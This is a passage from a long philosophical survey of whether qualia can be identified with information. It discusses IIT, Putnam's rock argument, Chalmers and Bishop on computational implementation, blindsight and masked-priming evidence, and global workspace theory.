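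Pockett reports that McFadden tries to avoid this inner reader by distinguishing arbitrary codes from information that preserves some of the structure of what it represents. The letters r, e and d have nothing in common with the colour, but a row of voltages that rises and falls like the outline of a hill shares some of the hill's structure. That might explain how a pattern could have content without a code. But the voltages also resemble many other things, such as a day's temperatures, so resemblance alone does not make them about the hill.

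In a letter to The New York Review of Books replying to Searle, Koch and Tononi agreed that experience exists absolutely, as Descartes saw, and that Shannon's information is relative to an observer. That is why IIT uses another notion, integrated information, which consists of differences that make a difference to the system itself. In *From Phenomenology to Mechanisms, and Back*, Tononi explains that Shannon's theory is about how well an observer can work out what went into a channel from what came out of it. The effects that matter in IIT, by contrast, need no observer, since two units that copy each other would go on doing so if nobody were looking.

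Gamez counts Tononi's theory among those that rely on Shannon's, and the early versions do use Shannon's mathematics. But the same formulas can describe either a listener's uncertainty about a message or the range of states that a mechanism leaves open, and the second use needs no listener. IIT's conclusion about the memory chip is much the same as Searle's. The cells store charge without acting on one another, like the photodiodes in a camera, so the chip as a whole has no integrated information, and the word "red" exists only for those who read it.

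In his rejoinder, Searle pointed out that Tononi had credited even a photodiode with consciousness, and that Koch had found integrated information in smartphones, personal computers, and protons and neutrons, which are each made of three quarks. Searle still insisted that the information in all of these is "in the eye of the beholder". But he did not explain why this is true of information as IIT defines it. Whether one quark affects another does not depend on an observer, and Searle would not say that gravity or magnetism is in the eye of the beholder. He could fairly object to using the word "information" for such effects, but that would not make them depend on an observer.

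He had a better objection, which he called the deepest. Even if Koch and Tononi could define integrated information without reference to an observer, and could determine from a system's physics exactly what information it had, they would still have to explain why the system should feel anything. Their letter doesn't explain this. In IIT's mathematics, their phrase "from its intrinsic perspective" means only that a system's states affect its own later states, although the word "perspective" suggests a subject. A swinging pendulum's states also affect its later states, since its position and speed now determine where it will be in a second. An experience exists for someone, and IIT needs a further argument to show that anything with effects on itself exists for itself in that sense. The argument it offers is the one from axioms, which gets from the existence of experience to causal power only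 by inference to a good explanation.

The philosopher Francis Fallon, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on IIT, thinks Koch and Tononi's reply to Searle succeeds. Searle had complained that a theory of information ignores causes, but IIT defines integrated information by causes and effects. Searle has always held that consciousness comes from special causal powers of the brain, without saying what these powers are, and Fallon suggests that he might have reason to welcome a theory that tries to identify them. Searle's own work offers some support for this. In the 1997 exchange, he allowed that people might one day build a conscious machine from nonbiological materials, as they have built artificial hearts, and he expected science to reach more general principles after it had worked out the biological details. He and IIT's defenders also agree that running the right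 program is not enough for consciousness.

Fallon is right that Searle's view and IIT are closer than either side admitted. But Searle thinks brain processes cause consciousness, whereas IIT identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself. Fallon notes that IIT's proponents could have made only the more modest claim that integrated information is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. Searle could accept that claim as a hypothesis about which causal powers matter, and still ask for evidence that a proton has enough of them.

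### Pockett's three objections

Searle argues that information cannot be consciousness because information depends on minds. Pockett reaches the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that information is independent of minds. She cites Floridi, who quotes the *Cambridge Dictionary of Philosophy* for the view that information is objective and would exist whether or not anyone encoded or transmitted it.

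The best answer is that something can be independent of observers and still be mental, as a headache is. The definitions rule out identifying a quale with information only if they also require information to be non-mental, and Shannon's, for example, does not mention minds. Pockett also complains that Chalmers never acknowledges redefining "information", but Chalmers does say that he is adapting Shannon's idea and leaving out meaning. Floridi's definition and the dictionary's are about the kind of content found in encyclopedias and databases, which nobody identifies with a quale such as the look of turquoise.

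Her second objection is that information is abstract and experience is concrete. She divides theories of consciousness into process theories, on which an experience depends on what the brain's representations do, and vehicle theories, on which it depends on what those representations are made of or are like in themselves. She considers processes and information abstract, like the letter A, whereas a chalk mark on a blackboard is concrete. She concludes that theories equating consciousness with information are really dualist, and credits Chalmers as one of the few to recognise this.

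The best answer is to identify a quale with an instance of information. A dent in a car door is a dent because of its shape, which could also occur in tin or plastic, but this particular dent is as concrete as the car and will disappear if a mechanic hammers it flat. Similarly, a turquoise quale might be a particular occurrence of a pattern in someone's brain. Pockett would say that this turns the theory into one about physical arrangements, and Gamez likewise says that one can convert any information theory into a physical theory by specifying the material. But a theory on which only the arrangement matters still differs from one on which only neurons will do, and people who say qualia are information usually mean the former. They don't need information to exist apart from every material, but they do have to say which features of the material count as part of the arrangement, and IIT and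 functionalism disagree about that.

Pockett's third objection is that the identity claim is untestable, because nobody can find out whether a machine with the right information has the quale. A beginner could write a program that prints "I feel hot" whenever a thermostat registers a high temperature, and hardly anyone would take the message as evidence of a feeling. Pockett concludes that the claim is unscientific, though she allows that it might be true.

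The best answer is the one IIT's defenders give about the unfolded twin, that people can judge a theory by how well it explains human consciousness and then apply it elsewhere. Tononi and Koch (2015) argue that this is what a theory of consciousness is for. Doctors would like to know whether patients with a few surviving islands of cortex are conscious, and the same question arises for preterm infants, other species and machines. A list of brain processes that accompany consciousness in healthy adults helps little in these cases. This answer works only if the evidence from people favours one theory over its rivals. Cerullo (2015) argues that the evidence doesn't favour IIT in this way, because he could make up a trivial theory that explains the same findings equally well.

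Gamez asks whether any experiment could distinguish the claim that consciousness goes with a pattern of information from the claim that it goes with a pattern in neurons. Replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job would not help, because her reports would stay the same and researchers would have to decide whether to believe them, as with the unfolded twin. He thinks an experiment on an ordinary brain might work. If a pattern occurred only in someone's neurons during a certain experience, and later only in her glia during the same experience, that would be good evidence that the experience goes with the pattern and not with the cells, though not that the experience and the pattern are identical. But Gamez sees no reason to think that patterns ever move from one material to another in a living brain.

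## The rock: whether every object runs every program

Gamez's memory chip does nothing while he reads it, so his objection may seem not to apply to theories that say a quale is a process. Which word a chip contains may depend on the reader, but whether a machine carries out a process seems to be a fact about the machine. Computationalism, the best-known of these theories, holds that anything that runs the right program has the experience that goes with it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam helped found computationalism in the 1960s, but he turned against it in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind.

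### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The programs in Putnam's proof are finite automata without input. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red is an automaton with three states. An object runs, or "implements", an automaton if we can sort the object's physical states into groups, one for each state of the automaton, so that being in one group causes the object to move to the group that the rule requires next.

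Putnam considers an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He argues that the rock is never in the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. He calls the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, the range for the second minute s₂, and so on. His automaton alternates between two states, A and B. He counts the rock as in A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The last column of the table applies the same method to the traffic light.

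| Minute starting at | Rock's physical state | Putnam's automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | green |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | amber |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | red |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | green |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | amber |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | red |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | green |

The rock must never repeat a state, because a state that occurred in both the first minute and the second would have to count as both A and B. If it meets this condition, the method works for an automaton of any size, as long as we divide the time finely enough. On Putnam's account, the rock therefore runs all these automata at once.

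Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Unlike Putnam, he gave no proof, and he thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the result. He was more concerned that computation, like information on his view, exists only relative to someone who interprets a physical process as computation.

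Searle's point about interpretation does less damage to computationalism than he supposed. He granted that a brain could contain a pattern of events with the same structure as a running program, and denied only that the pattern would be a computation by itself. A computationalist can agree not to call the pattern a computation and still say that it is what matters for experience. But if Putnam is right, such patterns are everywhere, so the computationalist still has to address the objection that a rock contains them too.

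### Every experience in every object

If running the right program is enough for an experience, and every rock runs every program, then every rock has every experience that a program can produce. A rock would taste coffee and also grieve for a friend during Putnam's seven minutes. Putnam concluded that computationalism can't be the basis for a theory of mind.

This is much stronger than ordinary panpsychism, or than the many tiny experiences that IIT implies. Putnam's rock would have an enormous number of experiences at the same time, each as rich as a person's. The philosopher Gary Bartlett calls the view that each object has very many minds at once "panpanpsychism".

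As in Gamez's argument, panpanpsychism would also leave computationalism unable to distinguish an anaesthetised brain from a waking one, because both would run every program. For each experience in a brain, there would be countless identical ones in rocks and walls, so anyone having an experience should conclude that she is probably a rock. Nearly everyone in the debate therefore treats panpanpsychism as absurd, but they disagree about whether computationalism leads to it.

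Putnam's proof doesn't cover brains, because brains receive input and his automata don't. The computer scientist Mark Bishop closes this gap in *Dancing with Pixies* with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel turns through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake. The wheel's next position depends on whether the brake is on. But if the brake stays off for seven seconds, a wheel that starts in position 1 goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, which is a single fixed sequence like that of an automaton without input.

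Bishop then imagines a robot that has experiences purely because its computer runs a certain program. Given a full record of the robot's sensor input from switch-on to switch-off, the computer's states also form a single sequence. A rock or a car's milometer can match that sequence in Putnam's way. If the robot's experience came from going through those states, the rock and the milometer would have it too, and there would be "little pixies dancing everywhere". Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that no computer has experiences merely because of the program it runs.

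Douglas Hofstadter had objected that one can draw up such mappings only after the run, when one already knows which states the program went through. Bishop replies that the robot could repeat the run with the same input, and one could then reuse the old table. That works for a milometer, which a mechanic can turn back to its starting number, but not for a rock, because on Putnam's own principle a rock never returns to an earlier state.

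### What would have happened

The most influential reply to Putnam is that his table describes one run of an automaton, and running an automaton takes more than matching one run. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the rule "A leads to B" has to hold however the object comes to be in A. If a child had picked up the rock at 12:03, the rock would have gone into a state that is not on Putnam's list. Putnam does argue that the rock's state in one minute determined its state in the next, but only given everything that affected the rock from outside in the meantime.

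The object must also have some provision for states that never occur. Suppose the traffic light has a night mode in which it alternates between flashing and dark. At noon it is in neither state, but a device with no provision for them isn't running the whole automaton, and Putnam's rock has none.

Chalmers then shows that a small repair would meet both objections. The object needs a clock, a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, as a decaying radioactive sample might. It also needs a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it, as a scratch on a rock might. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states count as green, amber, red, green and so on, and with the dial at 2 they count as flashing, dark, flashing, dark. The rock now has a night mode, because it would have gone through the flashing and dark states if someone had set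 the dial to 2. Most objects probably contain a clock and a dial, so they run every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are the wrong models for a mind. Their states follow a single sequence, or a few separate ones, whereas what a person thinks next depends on what she sees. He says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did but would not be a cognitive system.

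Automata that take input are harder to find in a rock, but they also lead to strange results. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number someone types, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a list of the numbers typed so far, it runs the second device's automaton, because each possible list can stand for the state the second device would have reached after the same numbers. By this reasoning, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would have the same mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. This would make a mind's inner workings irrelevant, though it is no longer panpsychism, because rocks don't behave like people.

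Chalmers's solution is to require that separate parts of the automaton correspond to separate parts of the object. For example, to find the pair of units that copy each other at every tick in a rock, one would need two regions, each with its own "on" and "off" states, such that each region always takes on the state the other has just had. This must hold for all four combinations of on and off, including any that never occur. Two regions might just meet this condition. But an automaton with 300 such units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a rock has no chance of responding correctly to all of them.

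In principle, one could still get around the definition by having every part keep a record of every other part's past. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, the records triple at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. With as many parts as a brain has, they would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. He admits that an adequate definition should exclude such systems on principle, not just because they are too large to exist. He also admits that his definition is too strict in one respect, since computers often move an item of data from one place in memory to another, and the item then has no region of its own.

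### Deleting what the program never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, accepts that the rock doesn't match the program's counterfactuals (what would have happened in other circumstances), but denies that they matter to experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) follows the philosopher Klein in stating the underlying puzzle, which is that computation depends on what could have happened, while experience seems to depend only on what does happen.

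Bishop imagines a robot that meets all of Chalmers's conditions and is looking at a red square. One by one, an engineer deletes the branches that the robot's program doesn't take while the square is in view. After enough deletions, the robot can go through only one sequence of states. But at every stage it still goes through the same states and reports the same red square. If the robot sees nothing at the end, its experience must have faded or disappeared along the way, although the engineer removed only unused branches.

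Chalmers objected that the deletions turn the robot into a clockwork toy, insensitive to its surroundings. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera link has broken, so that its image store always contains a red square. This robot is also insensitive to the scene, but its program receives the same numbers as when it sees a red square and presumably produces the same experience, as when a person hallucinates red. The answer is weak, because the broken robot's program still has all its branches and would take a different one if anything changed the numbers in the store. Chalmers had made a similar point about someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose inner states would still change if something stimulated her visual cortex.

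Bishop also overstates his case when he says that an unused branch could affect experience only by some nonphysical influence. The branch is a physical part of the machine, such as an idle circuit, so deleting it changes the machine. A wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile because of how its molecules are arranged now. IIT already implies that silent neurons contribute something to experience that disabled neurons don't.

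Bishop also discusses the objection that an automaton going through the states that mean "yes" has not recognised a word unless other words would have led to "no". Bishop replies that recognition may require this sensitivity, but experience does not. Functionalists will not accept such a sharp division, because they hold that seeing red consists partly in being able to tell it from green.

The deletions still create a difficulty for Chalmers. Bishop modelled them on Chalmers's own argument for functionalism, in which an engineer gradually replaces a person's neurons with chips that do the same job. Chalmers thought her experience could not fade during the process, because if it did, she would still insist that the colours were bright and would be badly wrong about her own mind. The half-deleted robot also insists that the square is bright red. Chalmers can reply that the robot, like a clockwork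 toy, makes no judgments and so can't be wrong. That is plausible once all the unused branches are gone, but less so when the robot has lost only a tenth of them and still answers most questions sensibly. A computationalist therefore seems to have to accept either that a replay of a mind's states can have experience or that experience can fade without affecting what the robot says.

Even if a replay has experience, Bishop needs another step to show that the rock would too. He claims that matching a rock's state with a program's state is no different from treating 5 volts as "true". But whenever a memory cell in the pruned robot is at 5 volts, the rest of the circuit responds in the same way. The minutes when Putnam's rock is in state A have nothing in common except that Putnam put them on the same list. Chalmers was reluctant to exclude such lists as unnatural because he knew of no objective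 test for a natural state, but later in the same paper he suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each of an automaton's transitions. Any requirement of that kind would exclude the rock but not the robot.

### Labels and interventions

Every version of the counterfactual reply depends on an object having its states and causal connections whether or not anyone describes them. Alexander Lerchner argued in 2026 that programs, at least, don't exist independently of description. Like Gamez, he stresses that the same voltages can be read in many ways, for example as Beethoven's Fifth or as a list of stock prices. On his view, a computation exists only once a conscious "mapmaker" has divided continuous physical changes into symbols, so computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it.

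Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, extend this argument to mechanistic accounts, on which a computation is something the organised parts of a real mechanism do. They say someone still has to decide which physical states count as the same and where the system ends. They add that if a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to. Stricter conditions mean fewer things belong to the type, but it remains abstract and so still needs a mapmaker. Bishop and Nasuto think experience depends instead on metabolism and on an organism's stake in staying alive.

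Being abstract doesn't mean that a computation needs a mapmaker. Triangularity is an abstract type shared by a road sign and a slice of pizza, but a triangular stone was triangular before anyone existed to notice. The choice of which physical states count as the same is a more serious worry, which *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) answers by distinguishing labels from interventions. Swapping the names 0 and 1 doesn't change any prediction about what a circuit will do if someone alters a voltage, so a label can't be wrong. A grouping of voltages can be wrong, because it implies that setting the circuit to any voltage in a group will have the same effect. Putnam's grouping is wrong by this test because it implies that a rock in state A will move to state B, and the rock won't do so if someone puts it in an oven.

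Ma and Kanai say that any computation relevant to experience must stay the same however the system's states are renamed. It must also consist of variables that constrain one another, so that interfering with one changes the others in characteristic ways. A table that lists an output for every input fails these conditions, and so does a replayed recording. A strip of two metals that bends with the temperature also fails, because described that way it has only one variable. Ma and Kanai present the conditions as necessary for experience, not sufficient. *Heads or Tails* (2025) similarly requires causal consistency between two systems, for simulation as well as implementation, although it treats simulation as relative to a person. By that standard, Searle's wall neither implements nor simulates Wordstar.

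A computation's boundaries are harder to settle by intervention. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, imagines a blind person who types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question off the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For the user, the process runs from the keyboard to the robot's voice, but an engineer repairing the laptop would stop at the screen. The causal connections are real in both cases, and physics gives no reason to prefer one boundary over the other.

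Ma and Kanai concede that theorists choose the boundary and the kinds of interference to consider, though experiments can show that a choice was bad. Most sciences can accept this, but for consciousness, as Percy points out, it would mean that one person's point of view could change whether another person is conscious. A computationalist should therefore say either that each real boundary encloses its own experience or that some principle selects one of them, as exclusion does in IIT.

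### How much panpsychism is left

If running a program requires separate parts that would also respond correctly in situations that don't arise, rocks run only trivial programs, not a brain's program or a word processor. Chalmers observes that every object implements an automaton with one state, and that most implement one with two. How much panpsychism remains therefore depends on how complex a program must be to involve experience. If any program is enough, rocks have experiences as simple as those Chalmers considered for thermostats, or simpler. If a program must be about as complex as a brain's, hardly anything without a brain has experience, except perhaps some computers. The limits on implementation determine which programs an object runs, but a computationalist needs a separate argument about which programs involve experience.

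Supporters of computational theories want experience to affect what a system does, to be possible in any suitable material, and to be absent from most things. Percy doubts that any existing computational theory can have all three. Identifying an algorithm involves arbitrary choices, which he thinks put pressure on every such theory to weaken at least one of these claims. He thinks some complex algorithm might escape the problem, but none that theorists have specified so far.

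A milder form of panpanpsychism also survives, in which a single computer or brain could have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs at once would have two minds, and he suggests attributing a mind to an object together with a program, not to the object alone. He also expects a brain to implement many automata, depending on which part of it one considers and in how much detail. An automaton that left out a single neuron would be almost as complex as the complete one, which brings back the near-duplicate experiences that troubled his double-aspect principle. A computationalist who wants only one mind in each head has to say which of the brain's programs determines what the person feels.

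## The unconscious brain: information that no one reports feeling

Researchers can use a person's reports to learn which brain processes determine what she feels, but most of the information in her brain never appears in those reports. While a woman reads a novel, her brain adjusts the size of her pupils, keeps her upright and works out which noun goes with which verb, yet she will usually say that she was aware only of the story. This is a problem for the claim that all information is felt. But she may have felt some of these things faintly and not thought them worth mentioning, so psychologists have looked for cases in which information clearly affects what people do even though they deny, under careful questioning, that they experienced it.

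### Blindsight

Most signals that travel from the eyes to the cortex arrive first at the primary visual cortex. Damage to it on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and others found that some of these patients could still guess what was in the blind half much better than chance, a condition known as blindsight. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) explains that some visual signals reach other parts of the brain by routes that bypass the damaged area. GY, the most studied patient, lost his sight on the right in a road accident at the age of eight. In some experiments he could almost always tell which way something was moving, while reporting that he was not aware of it.

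Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman whom a brain haemorrhage had left blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. They flashed a triangle, a circle or a square, and she pressed buttons to report whether she had seen it and which shape it was. In the blind area she reported seeing 7 of the 33 shapes and named 6 of those correctly. She denied seeing the other 26, but named 12 of them correctly. Someone guessing would get about 9 of the 26 right on average, and 12 or more about one time in eight. GR's score is therefore much weaker evidence of unreported vision than GY's.

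The experimenters then repeated the test with four possible answers: a clear image, an almost clear image, a weak glimpse or nothing. This time her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in the blind area as well as in the healthy one. Her answers also suggested that in the yes-or-no test she had said yes only for clear images. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that GR's vision in the blind area was degraded but conscious, and that she had denied seeing things because her standard for saying yes was too high.

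The philosopher Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, defends the same conclusion about blindsight in general. He uses signal detection theory, which, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, separates how well someone can tell a stimulus from its absence (sensitivity) from how readily she says yes (bias). Suppose the signal in a patient's brain is on average two standard deviations stronger when there is a flash than when there is none. With no bias, she would report about 84 per cent of the flashes. With GY's threshold for saying yes, which was about two standard deviations higher than an unbiased person's, she would report only 16 per cent. But if the experimenter shows her two intervals and asks which one contained the flash, her caution no longer matters, because she only has to choose the stronger signal. She would then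 be right about 92 per cent of the time. She would seem to see without awareness, although both sets of answers depend on a single signal, which may well be conscious.

This fits GY's results with moving stimuli, but his results with stationary ones are harder to explain. He did better at choosing between intervals than at saying yes or no, even after researchers corrected for his caution. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports the same gap in two monkeys with damage on one side. Phillips replies that GY's threshold may have shifted from one trial to the next, making his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they were. In another experiment, a striped patch appeared in the upper or lower part of GY's blind field, and he had to say where it was *not*. At high contrast he chose the patch's actual position 62 per cent of the time, almost as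 often as when he had to say where it was (64 per cent). Defenders of unconscious vision say that anyone who had consciously seen the patch would have chosen the other position.

Phillips suggests that GY followed the rule "choose the stronger side unless you see the patch", and was so cautious that he hardly ever counted himself as seeing it. The rule fits the figures, but it is odd that someone who could feel which side was stronger would not simply choose the other one. Phillips fairly asks in return why GY could not use the information to make the opposite choice, if it was available for a slow, deliberate choice.

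All eight cortically blind people in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported some sensation in the blind field, though four did so on fewer than a tenth of trials. Derrien and colleagues describe patients with the reverse of blindsight, who can feel that something has appeared but do no better than chance when asked about it. Blindsight therefore shows that what people can do with visual information doesn't always match what they say they see, but it is much less certain that people with blindsight experience nothing.

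### Numbers that nobody sees

Caution can't fully explain the results of masked priming experiments, because participants do badly at detecting the hidden stimulus even when they have to guess. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press a button with one hand if a number was larger than 5 and with the other if it was smaller. Just before each number, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds, between two strings of random letters that hid it. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden and visible numbers were on the same side of 5 than when they were on opposite sides. So their brains had taken in the hidden number, compared it with 5 and begun to prepare a response. Recordings of brain activity also showed the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand starting to respond to the hidden number. But in separate tests, people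 could not reliably tell whether there had been a hidden number.

Some researchers count people as unaware of something only if they do no better than chance when they have to guess about it, while others accept a person's sincere denial of awareness. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* calls these the objective and subjective thresholds. Blindsight meets only the subjective threshold. Masked priming comes close to meeting both, so it is better evidence of unfelt information. However, a short test can miss a slight ability, so people who seem to perform at chance may actually do better. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that several cases of supposedly unconscious perception disappeared when researchers used graded scales instead of yes-or-no questions, though it does not rule out unconscious perception.

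### The cerebellum and the sleeping cortex

The cerebellum, which lies below the back of the cortex and has most of the brain's neurons, uses a constant stream of information about the body's position to correct movements as they happen. Doctors in China found that a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea had been born without one. She had not walked until she was seven, and her movements and speech were still somewhat clumsy, but she was married with a daughter and could describe her symptoms like anyone else. Her brain may have found other ways to do the cerebellum's work, so the effects of damage in adults matter too. Adults who lose part of the cerebellum become unsteady and sometimes have trouble with planning, language and controlling their emotions, but they do not report that colours have faded or that part of the world has gone missing, as people can after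 damage to a much smaller piece of the visual cortex.

A sleeping brain is an even clearer case, because its neurons and most of their connections are the same as when it is awake. The cortex goes on firing in deep sleep, and the sleeper keeps her memories, but people woken from deep sleep often say they were experiencing nothing. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and others have developed a way to measure what changes. They hold a coil against the person's head, send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. A computer works out which places responded at which moments, writes the result as a grid of ones and zeros, and compresses the grid much as it would compress a file.

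If only the area under the coil responds, the grid is nearly all zeros and compresses to almost nothing. It also compresses well if the whole cortex responds in the same way at once. The compressed grid stays large only if the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. The perturbational complexity index is this compressed size on a scale from 0 to 1.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) measured the index in 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one. They then tested brain-injured patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 who showed slight signs of consciousness, such as following a mirror with their eyes, 36 scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of the 43 who showed no such signs. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index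 may have misclassified them, and there was no independent way to find out.

The index is useful to doctors and good evidence that a person's experience depends on how the parts of her cortex affect one another. It is weaker evidence for the identity claim because, as Barrett and colleagues noted, the results also fit theories that don't make that claim. The cutoff comes from people's reports, so it is convenient for sorting human patients but doesn't settle Chalmers's question about how simple a system could be and still have experience. A city's telephone exchange might also respond to a magnetic pulse in a complicated way, but nobody would conclude from a score of 0.4 that the exchange was conscious.

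### Broadcast information

If most of the brain's information is not part of the person's experience, a natural response is to limit the identity claim to the information that is part of it. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a very small "global workspace". Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all of these processes. Dehaene and others have developed this into a theory about neurons. In their theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the cortex suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, which they call "ignition".

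Global workspace theory explains the evidence well. A masked number triggers activity that affects the motor cortex but fades before it ignites the network. The cerebellum can do its work without the workspace. In deep sleep, activity does not spread far enough for a broadcast. If felt information is broadcast information, hardly anything has experience, because a thermostat or a rock has no specialised processes to broadcast to.

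Even so, defenders of the theory need to specify how much of a workspace is enough. In a large office building, many smoke detectors report to one control panel. When one of them detects smoke, the panel ignores the routine signals from the rest and sends an alarm to the sirens, lifts, fire doors and fire brigade. The panel is broadcasting selected information to many specialised devices, so a defender who doesn't want the building to feel anything has to add a further condition. A minimum number of receivers looks unpromising, for the reasons Chalmers gave against thresholds. A better condition might concern what the receivers do with the information, such as remembering it, reasoning about it and planning, but then broadcasting alone would no longer make information felt.

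According to the theory, a sound is conscious because it entered the workspace. Chalmers's main objection is that this does not explain why information broadcast there should be felt at all. An identity theorist will reply, as Smart did about brain processes, that nothing needs explaining if experience and broadcasting are one thing. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* makes a different objection, that such a small, short-lived store could hardly hold as much information as solving a complex problem might require.

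### A test of two theories

Because IIT and the workspace theory narrow the identity claim so differently, an experiment that favoured one of them would also be evidence about which information is felt. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supporters of the two theories designed together. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some lay in a brain scanner, others sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

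IIT's supporters expected areas at the back of the cortex to hold information about a picture, and to stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the person saw it. The workspace theory's supporters expected the front of the cortex to ignite briefly when the picture appeared and again when it vanished, since the person's experience changes both times.

| Question | Back of the cortex | Front of the cortex |
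|---|---|---|
| Could a computer tell faces from objects? | Yes, with over 95 per cent accuracy | Yes, with about 70 per cent accuracy |
| Could it tell which way a face was turned? | Yes, with about 95 per cent accuracy | Not from the electrodes or the scanner |
| Did the activity have the predicted timing? | Partly: 8 of 53 electrodes that responded to faces stayed active while the face was there | No: none of 655 electrodes showed both responses |
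| Did areas synchronise as predicted? | Only briefly | Not on the agreed measure, though a later analysis found some synchrony |

The absence of lasting synchrony counts against IIT's account of the brain, and the missing response when pictures vanished counts against the workspace theory's. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing response, because the same electrodes at the front of the cortex picked up a strong response when pictures appeared. The participants could presumably see which way a face was turned, yet the front of the cortex seemed to contain little or no information about it. If only broadcast information is felt, that information should have been in the workspace. A defender of the theory can answer that the workspace also includes areas further back, or that the electrodes were too coarse to detect this information. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the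 front of the cortex broadcasts only some conscious contents, such as general categories.

The timing results also bear on the identity claim. According to the workspace theory, the broadcast lasts a fraction of a second, and the brain then keeps the information in a silent form until the next change. But someone who looks at a face for a second and a half sees it the whole time. That experience can't be identical with an event that is over in a third of a second, so a defender of identity has to count the silent trace as part of the experience. Similarly, information in the back of the cortex about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second, though the face was still there, turned the same way.

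These results concern where each theory places consciousness in the brain, and supporters could change the location and keep the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the limits of the measurements. Every picture in the experiment was easy to see, so weak signals could not excuse a failed prediction. That made it a fair test of the two theories, but without any unfelt information it could not show what distinguishes felt information from unfelt. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice. These animals allow much finer recordings, but a mouse cannot describe what it saw.

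### Information about the world

Another narrower claim is that qualia are a certain kind of semantic information. The philosophers Michael Tye and Fred Dretske hold that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. On their view, the turquoise quale is the way an experience represents a surface as being, whether or not the surface is really there.

This makes it important to explain what gives a brain state its content, which the memory chip example left open. Dretske argues in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A speedometer's needle represents speed because engineers gave it that function. The senses acquired their functions through evolution, so their states represent colours and temperatures without anyone to interpret them. Dretske adds that the information has to feed a system that can form beliefs.

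A thermostat meets neither condition, because its function comes from its makers and it has no beliefs. Tye excludes it with a similar requirement, that the content of an experience be "poised", meaning ready to affect what the person believes and wants. He also requires that the content not depend on the person having concepts for everything she sees. A masked number and the information that guides GY's guesses are not poised, because they produce no beliefs unless an experimenter asks for a guess.

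Dretske's answer avoids the need for an inner reader, but it has a consequence that most people find very hard to believe. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact duplicate of a living woman, the duplicate would have no evolutionary history, so none of its states would have functions. Dretske accepted that it would feel nothing, although its brain would be exactly like hers. This conflicts with the idea that a quale depends on what is going on in someone now.

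Tye's theory doesn't have this consequence, but it relies heavily on the requirement that information be poised, or ready to affect beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block imagines a blindsight patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that beliefs about his blind side come to him without anyone asking. Block thinks we can conceive of this patient as still seeing nothing there. Nobody has found such a patient, and Tye can say that these beliefs don't come from the rich, map-like content of normal vision. But the example makes it hard to see why being ready to affect beliefs should make an unfelt state felt.

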